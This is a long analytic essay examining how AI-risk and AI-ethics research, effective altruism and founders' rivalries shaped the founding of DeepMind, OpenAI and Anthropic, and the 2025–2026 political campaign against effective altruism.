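- 0.682 ÷ 0.318 ≈ 2.14 links within ethics

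Of every 5.91 links, 4.91 stay within a field. That is 83.1%, which matches the headline figure exactly, so the calculation can't have counted links to mixed authors as a separate group. It must have either left these authors out or assigned them to one field or the other. If it left them out, it excluded the people most likely to work across the two fields.

The rest are still divided. If the pure authors had picked partners at random, only about half of their links would have stayed within a field.

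Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people hold the two fields together is weaker. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of these chains. (Their abstract says 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the effect therefore arises because a few prolific authors connect almost everyone in such networks. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

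Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 papers on AI safety. One of them read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three categories. Ethics papers were most often about discrimination, and safety papers about badly specified systems. Researchers in both fields were interested in explaining what models do, in unreliable benchmarks and in the lack of adequate governance. The language of the two sets also grew more alike over time, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of this by making all scientific prose sound the same.

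These results describe the fields long after DeepMind and OpenAI began, since the earliest ethics papers in either study date from 2018. The safety papers are also not a purely outside influence on companies, because some came from the companies themselves. As *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted, AI safety had no independent conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore gathered many of their safety papers from individual organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

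### Interviews and observation

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge, through an ethnography of its forums, career advice, forecasting, papers and prizes. They concluded in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism had merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

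Ahmed told Hendrix that her team's interest began with funding in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation was giving large grants. She said some computer science professors took its money to free themselves from a semester's teaching without asking what it was meant to promote. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said that the community's members tended to have studied computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and that many had read *Superintelligence*. Ahmed is a critic of the community and used to work at AI Now, which may affect her account.

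The study convincingly describes how someone might read Bostrom at university, join a student group and end up at an AI company. This helps explain where the labs found staff, but not why anybody started them. According to 80,000 Hours, more than a thousand people were working full time on AI risk by 2025, so most of the community that Ahmed's team studied did not exist when Altman wrote to Musk.

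Ahmed also said she had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism, or to play it down. If founders followed similar advice, their failure to credit sources would be only weak evidence that those sources didn't influence them. But treating silence as a sign of concealment is risky, because then no evidence could count against influence.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what mistakes their community had made. A post on the same project, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, gives the number of specialists as 17. Many thought the main danger was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, though the interviewer met more disagreement than expected. Even AI safety specialists evidently drew different conclusions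 from the literature on existential risk, so one cannot infer a founder's beliefs from the people they associated with.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about how useful it is to study the people who use AI, for instance through experiments or interviews. Technical researchers valued such work less than others did, and worked less often with people from other disciplines. This suggests that the divide is partly about what counts as evidence. The respondents had 4.4 years of experience on average, so a typical one entered the field around 2021 or 2022, after all three main labs had begun. The survey reached most of them through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, which probably attracts people friendlier than average to the other side.

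### Researchers' bargaining power

*Activism by the AI Community* suggests how academic ideas could influence a company without persuading its founder. In the paper, Haydn Belfield of the Cambridge centre for existential risk reviewed campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers from 2013 to 2019. He explained their successes by arguing that experts who agree with each other can influence policy while an issue is new and officials are uncertain, and that employees who are hard to replace can bargain.

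In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the American military's Project Maven. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. He also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general.

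Even a founder indifferent to AI risk had a reason to promise safety if it helped recruit scarce researchers who cared about that risk, which helps explain OpenAI's early recruiting. But it is hard to tell how often such campaigns succeeded, because Belfield chose his examples as illustrations and did not count all the failed attempts.

Employees can also use their bargaining power against oversight, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. Belfield expected researchers' power to depend on how cohesive they remained and how scarce they were. OpenAI's staff were very cohesive and hard to replace, but they also had shares worth billions of dollars to protect, which they did not have when Belfield was writing.

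### How a study could measure influence on founders

None of these studies directly measures whether academic ideas influenced the founding of a company. One that did would have to include founders who had no contact with those ideas, and would have to establish what each founder knew beforehand. It might work like this:

1. List every company that people founded between 2010 and 2024 to build general-purpose AI, including those that failed.
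2. Use emails, event records and early writings to find out which founders had met research on AI risk or fairness before they registered the company.
3. Give the first legal documents to lawyers who do not know which founders these are, and ask them to look for specific features, such as a limit on profits or outsiders who choose directors.
4. Record other possible causes, including the country, the law firm, the investors and the founders' previous employers.

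The last step matters because a simple comparison could be badly misleading. Suppose there were 200 companies and some law firms recommended public benefit corporations to all their clients.

| Companies with unusual governance | Founder knew AI-risk research | Founder did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clients of those law firms | 16 of 40 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Other companies | 1 of 10 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
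| All companies | 17 of 50 (34%) | 24 of 150 (16%) |

In this example, founders who knew the research were about twice as likely to choose unusual governance, but only because they were more likely to use law firms that recommended it. Among companies whose law firms gave the same advice, knowing the research made no difference. The same check would be needed for the real founders, and it could show an effect or none.

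Researchers would also have to study motive separately from legal form, which would require letters and drafts from before the company existed. Founders rarely publish these. If researchers relied on lawsuits to obtain them, they would learn most about companies whose founders had quarrelled, as OpenAI's did. Founders could help by depositing their early papers in an archive sealed for about twenty years, after which the papers would be less likely to embarrass them or help a competitor.

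## Later testimony and rival explanations

Until more founders open their private papers, much of this history depends on what they say years later, in interviews, on social media and in court. By then they know how things turned out, and most have something to gain or protect. Hassabis, for instance, failed to get the governance structures he wanted and later decided that such structures matter little. A later statement deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interests or fits records from the time.

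### Altman on Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He added that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". No other founder is known to have given a writer on AI risk so much credit for a company's existence.

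The claim about DeepMind fits the older evidence, because Hassabis met Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. The claim about OpenAI has less support. In early 2015 Altman praised Bostrom's book and thanked the head of Yudkowsky's institute for comments on a draft, but none of the founders' archived emails mentions Yudkowsky. Altman may have known something that isn't in the emails.

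Altman may also have been teasing Yudkowsky, who had been warning that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed. Smoking Robot interpreted the tweet as a retort to those warnings. Hearing that he had helped start the company would especially annoy such a critic. But the joke works only if there is some truth in it, and Altman had no obvious financial or legal reason to make the claim up.

Altman may have meant by "critical" that Yudkowsky's writing convinced him AGI was possible, convinced him it was dangerous, or produced a group of researchers OpenAI could hire. Whichever he meant, he was crediting a self-taught writer without a university post, so the tweet is better evidence that blogs and conferences had influence than that academic research did.

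Other writers have since made the compliment sound stronger. Altman wrote in a follow-up that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. But Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of a book by Adam Becker, describes Yudkowsky as someone "who Sam Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize".

### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Elon Musk gives a different reason for OpenAI's existence. He testified on 28 April 2026, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Eva Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In his account, Page predicted at a meeting in 2015 that AI would bring utopia. When Musk worried about the risks, Page accused him of favouring humans over the digital life forms of the future.

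Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and ran a competitor, xAI, so it suited him to tell the jury that he had started OpenAI to defend humanity from Google. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes" over a lost power struggle. But Musk did not invent the story about Google for the trial, because he had already told it to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, whose book came out in 2023, the year before Musk sued.

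Isaacson dated the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Musk dated it to 2015. If Isaacson was right, Musk waited two years to act on it. If it happened in 2015, the month matters, because Altman proposed the lab on 25 May that year and Musk agreed to a fuller plan on 24 June. On either date, the quarrel could explain why Musk agreed, but it was Altman who proposed the lab. Page is not known to have given his own account.

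The insult comes from moral philosophy. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it as a term for unjustified prejudice against animals. Page apparently extended the idea to machines. If digital minds matter as much as human ones, being replaced by them may not be a tragedy. Bostrom's paperclip machine is a different problem because it would replace us with something worthless. Page and Musk therefore seem to have disagreed about what is worth preserving as well as how dangerous AI would be.

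Musk used *Star Trek* and *The Terminator* to explain his hopes and fears in court. His choice of examples shows very little about what he had read, because a witness trying to persuade nine jurors has good reason to cite films they are likely to know instead of Oxford philosophy.

### Anthropic's founders and effective altruism

If anything, Altman has exaggerated his company's debt to Yudkowsky, whereas Anthropic's founders now play down their connection to effective altruism. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) collects several examples. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, called it "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted he is not a member of the movement.

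Yet *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that *Time* magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Daniela Amodei spoke more warmly on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, where she called her brother "a very early GiveWell fan". She married GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky.

Her statements do not contradict each other. A person can read GiveWell, follow its advice and never want to be called an effective altruist, and Scribner notes that neither Amodei has identified as one. But the label also became a much greater liability after Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud in 2022, and again when the White House turned against the movement while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The denials are good evidence of how the founders want people to see them now. Dario Amodei's donation in 2009, his comments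 on Karnofsky's draft in 2012 and the house they later shared are better evidence of what influenced the founders before 2021. They show that he knew the movement's ideas and some of its leaders well, but not that he would have been unconcerned about AI without it.

### Google, ambition and recruitment

None of these statements rules out more ordinary motives, such as rivalry. The main evidence for rivalry is what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about Google and DeepMind. The usual reply is that this rivalry came partly from beliefs about how powerful AGI would be. Rivalry with Google also cannot explain the founding of DeepMind in 2010, when its founders had no comparable competitor.

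By 2022 the link between rivalry and safety was less clear. That October, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. In the passage Willison quotes from the lawsuit, Altman wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", and thought it would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". OpenAI's founders had defended openness as a way to spread the benefits of AI and, in private, as a way to recruit, but Altman now valued it as a way to discourage competitors. The email is strong evidence of how he thought about competition in 2022, but he wrote it almost seven years after the founding.

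A more cynical explanation is that the founders wanted to build AGI anyway and borrowed arguments that made this look responsible. Hassabis had planned a career in AI since he was about twenty. In 2008 Legg asked whether anyone should build a superintelligent machine, and two years later he helped start a company to build one. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of money had influenced them.

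The founders sometimes held to these arguments when they were inconvenient, though, which suggests that the arguments were not only an excuse. Altman called for regulation before he had a lab. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for limits that would have bound them too, and Sutskever and Brockman confronted their largest donor over who would control AGI. Ambition is still the best explanation for why these people built AI instead of campaigning against it. But believing that AGI could be catastrophic may lead an ambitious person to demand an ethics board, or to start a nonprofit rather than an ordinary company.

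OpenAI's founders clearly used their mission to recruit, since Brockman and Musk worded the launch announcement for that purpose, but the mission was not their only attraction. On a podcast in September 2023, Altman called Musk an early "talent magnet" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI*). Musk had recently started a competing company, so Altman had little reason to flatter him. If Musk's fame drew researchers, OpenAI needed its mission somewhat less than the recruiting explanation implies.

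The recruiting explanation accounts for slogans much better than for legal restrictions that investors had to sign. Recruiting with such slogans also brings in employees who believe them. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, Pirate Wires (2026) reported. An employer that cared only about filling jobs would be unlikely to want that.

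### Talk of extinction as marketing

Many critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it helps them. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives have a new approach. In his account, they draw attention to enormous future dangers so that present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small, and they present themselves as the only people who can handle the technology.

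Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a moratorium on training new language models, but none of the executives who signed stopped work. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He also argues that Musk had tried the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to undermine a planned high-speed railway in California. He thinks the executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, and does not insist that they conspired.

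Musk's behaviour fits this explanation well, since he registered xAI in the same month that he called for a pause. Other evidence fits less well. The Future of Life Institute organised the March letter, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Kayser-Bril says that government documents from around 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. A White House report from October 2016 discussed machines that might escape human control, though it concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. The AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 imposed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not done. If the companies hoped to avoid regulation by talking about future risks, they only partly succeeded.

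Kayser-Bril thinks the companies talk about catastrophe to avoid rules, but J. D. Vance, the American vice president, suspected that they do it to get them. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vance hinted that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Both explanations could be right if a company wants strict rules for hypothetical systems that only a rich developer could build, and few rules for the products it already sells.

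Neither motive can explain where the argument came from. I. J. Good wrote about the control of ultraintelligent machines in 1965, Bostrom published on the subject in 2003, and Legg discussed it in his thesis before DeepMind had a name, an investor or a product. Altman asked for regulation in March 2015, when he had no AI company to protect. These dates refute the claim that companies invented the danger to sell software, but not Kayser-Bril's more limited claim that executives found an old argument useful in 2023.

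A third reply is that such warnings can hurt the company that makes them. By September 2026, Dario Amodei's warnings had made him a target for Donald Trump's allies, which Curi and Caputo describe as worrying for investors just before Anthropic's share sale. The warnings may still have helped Anthropic with recruits and with customers who want a careful supplier, so this is evidence against the marketing explanation only for that period.

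Critics can object to the companies' focus without calling anyone insincere. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme positions about superintelligence weaken AI governance. Their position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, is also from AlgorithmWatch.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, who founded the DAIR institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres have proposed a much broader explanation. In a 2024 paper, they argue that the race to build AGI came out of seven overlapping movements, whose initials Torres combined to form "TESCREAL".

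| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, from the late 1980s |
| Singularitarianism | Machine intelligence will soon surpass ours and transform the world |
| Cosmism | People will merge with technology and spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better; Yudkowsky founded the community |
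| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future matter a great deal morally |

The argument starts from a shared hope that technology will produce "posthumans" who live extremely long lives and settle the universe. People with this hope want to build superintelligent AGI because it looks like the quickest way there, but some of them notice that it could kill everyone first. On this account, people who want to race ahead and people who predict doom share a world view, which Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their further claims that many in the movement to build AGI still hold eugenicists' prejudices, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them evade accountability.

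Torres's claims about causes have varied in strength. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a Truthdig article written before the paper appeared, Torres called these ideologies "a central reason" why OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to build AGI, and acknowledged that Microsoft and Google wanted profits. In *TESCREAL*, a later entry in an Oxford reference work, Torres went further and concluded that the race began in order to fulfil a "cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

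The thesis has real evidence behind it, especially for DeepMind. Legg admired the Singularity Institute, and DeepMind reached Thiel through the institute's summit. Torres credits Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian, with naming AGI, and Goertzel has said that Legg suggested the term to him. Fear of AGI is an odd reason to build it, and the founders plainly also hoped it would bring wonderful things. The thesis accounts for that hope, which the literature on risk cannot explain.

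Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts the claim of shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay leads to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that AI will do much to shape that future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

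But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. David Wood, the transhumanist who summarised Legg's 2009 lecture on his blog, has a similar complaint. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, he argues that a hostile reader can always find someone in a large community who has said something frightening, and then blame everyone else in it.

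These writers are not neutral. Torres, a former longtermist, knows the movement from inside but may also have a convert's zeal. Gebru runs an institute that offers an alternative to the big AI companies. Brennan's article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and Wood was defending a community he belongs to.

The dates are a more serious problem for the thesis. Researchers have wanted to build machines as intelligent as people since the 1950s, decades before the Extropians. By Torres's own account, effective altruists developed longtermism in the early 2010s, too late for it to have inspired DeepMind. DeepSeek's founder, who also set out to build AGI, has no known connection to any of the seven movements. The thesis is also hard to test because it counts both Yudkowsky and Andreessen as examples, so hardly any attitude to AGI would count against it.

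The more limited version is convincing for the founders. Transhumanist circles gave Legg and some early investors an ambition, a vocabulary and a fear. Gebru and Torres have not shown that these circles caused the race as a whole. Most of the influence the two describe came through mailing lists, summits and friendships outside universities.

### The charge that the warnings sped up the race

Altman meant his tweet as a compliment, or at least as a joke, but some people who study existential risk would see it as an accusation. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom inspired the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, their warnings may have hastened the danger they wanted to prevent. Some of Yudkowsky's readers think he made things worse by his own standards.

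The warnings could have had this effect in several ways. They drew talented people's attention to AGI, and the conferences about them introduced founders to investors. The related research was useful too. Christiano, Dario Amodei and Legg had worked on a method for training AI from human judgments as safety research, and OpenAI used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

Whether this did harm depends on two periods of time. Suppose that AGI would arrive in T years and reliable ways to control it in S years, so that the margin for safety is T − S. The warnings bring AGI forward by a years and safety methods forward by b years. The new margin is

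(T − a) − (S − b) = (T − S) + (b − a)

The warnings therefore reduced the margin only if they sped up AGI more than they sped up safety research.

The speed-up, a, depends on what would have happened without the warnings. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as a made-up example, suppose there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would not have existed without them, and that in that case another company would have done the same work two years later. The expected speed-up is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 year. If the warnings also brought safety research forward by 18 months, the margin grew by six months, but if they brought it forward by only six months, the margin shrank by six months.

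For the charge to hold, the following would all have to be true:

- The warnings caused somebody to start or fund a lab who would otherwise have done something else.
- No other group would have done the same work at about the same time.
- The warnings did less to speed up safety research than to speed up AGI.
- The new labs were not so much more careful than the alternatives that this made up for the lost time.

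The first condition is plausible for Altman, who wrote about the danger just before he proposed a lab. It is less plausible for Hassabis, who wanted to build AI anyway, though he might have struggled to raise money without the summit. DeepMind may matter more than OpenAI, because Altman and Musk started OpenAI largely in response to Google, which had bought DeepMind. If Hassabis had not met Thiel at the summit, there might have been no DeepMind for Google to buy, and OpenAI's founders would have had less to fear. That meeting could therefore have done more to start the race than any book.

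The second condition is doubtful for research. Google had its own AI group from 2011, and in 2017 its staff published the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's language models. The condition is more plausible for products. Google had language models but did not release a chatbot like ChatGPT before OpenAI did, and Helen Toner and her colleagues found that OpenAI's launch led competitors to hurry.

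People who agree about the danger disagree about the last condition. One reply to the charge is that AGI would otherwise have come from finance or from large technology companies whose leaders had never thought about losing control of it. But extra competitors usually raise the risk in the Oxford race model, and one of those large companies bought DeepMind within four years of its founding.

The charge that arguments about AI risk sped up the race by inspiring the founders is plausible but unproven. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that the founders' talk of risk was only for show, since that view implies the arguments did not motivate them.

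### Effective altruism as a political target

In November 2025, the question of who influenced the AI companies started to become political. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Eva Roytburg (2025), he was alleging a $1 billion plot by a shadowy network linked to effective altruism.

At the end of February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He wanted the military to have unrestricted access to its models for every lawful purpose. In a statement reprinted in Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*, he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and mocked its "defective altruism". Effective altruists disagreed about how to respond. In the forum discussion *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain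 risk* (2026), one argued that AI alignment didn't have to set them against Trump's supporters, while another replied that they had to tell the truth even if some politicians disliked it.

The attacks became a campaign in September, after several AI leaders called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration was deliberately casting effective altruists as the enemy. According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), the administration wanted to prevent new regulation because it feared that the US would lose ground to China and that the stock market would fall. The campaign did not obviously work, since a *Politico* poll found that 63%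 of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

That month a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that a political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network, and labelled their connections "The Anthropic knot". Some of the connections are real, but Forlini traces the movement to two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who in 2009 started a pledge to give to effective charities. As far as is known, Dario Amodei was only a donor that year.

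Conservative writers made similar use of Bankman-Fried. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) sums up the argument in its title. Bankman-Fried was a large investor, but "godfather" is misleading because he was not involved near the beginning.

Other critics complain that effective altruists are too friendly to the industry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) treats Anthropic's promises to avert an apocalypse as pious talk from people who are bringing one closer. More specifically, members of the movement have argued that safety organisations will find it hard to call for limits on Anthropic if they depend on money from its shares.

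Each critic emphasises a different part of the same history.

| Account | Claim | What older records show |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, in Curi and Caputo | Dario Amodei helped build effective altruism | He was a donor and an informal adviser to Karnofsky |
| Strom | Bankman-Fried was Anthropic's godfather | FTX's money came in April 2022, and the company began in January 2021 |
| Sacks, in Roytburg | A network of rich effective altruists is behind distrust of AI | They funded much of the research on risk, but Good and Legg wrote before that funding existed |
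| Williams | The movement is too close to AI companies | Open Philanthropy joined OpenAI's board in 2017, and wealthy supporters invested in Anthropic from 2021 |

Williams's claim fits the records better than the others do, but most of the ties he objects to formed after the companies had started. Those ties are therefore better evidence of how the companies affected the movement than of why anyone founded the companies.

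The dispute also affects how people interpret a person's history. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with human survival. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, points out that Coxon had these fears before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and presents his resignation as part of an organised media campaign. Goertzel works on AGI himself and rejects such fears, though he accepts that Coxon's seem heartfelt. He treats the fact that Coxon had long held them as a sign of manipulation, whereas a long-held belief is normally a sign of sincerity and is the main reason to believe that Legg meant what he wrote.

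In May 2026 the conservative group Humans First, which the Trump supporter Amy Kremer represents, published a letter calling for careful regulation of AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she might be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of something effective altruists had launched. The answer would not settle whether her proposals are good.

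Founders now have strong reasons to deny any connection to effective altruism, while their opponents have strong reasons to exaggerate it. Money will also complicate later accounts. Pirate Wires, which is hostile to the movement, estimates that founders and employees of AI companies have pledged shares worth well over $100 billion to philanthropy. Some of that money may go to the research institutes whose scholars would be best placed to write this history.
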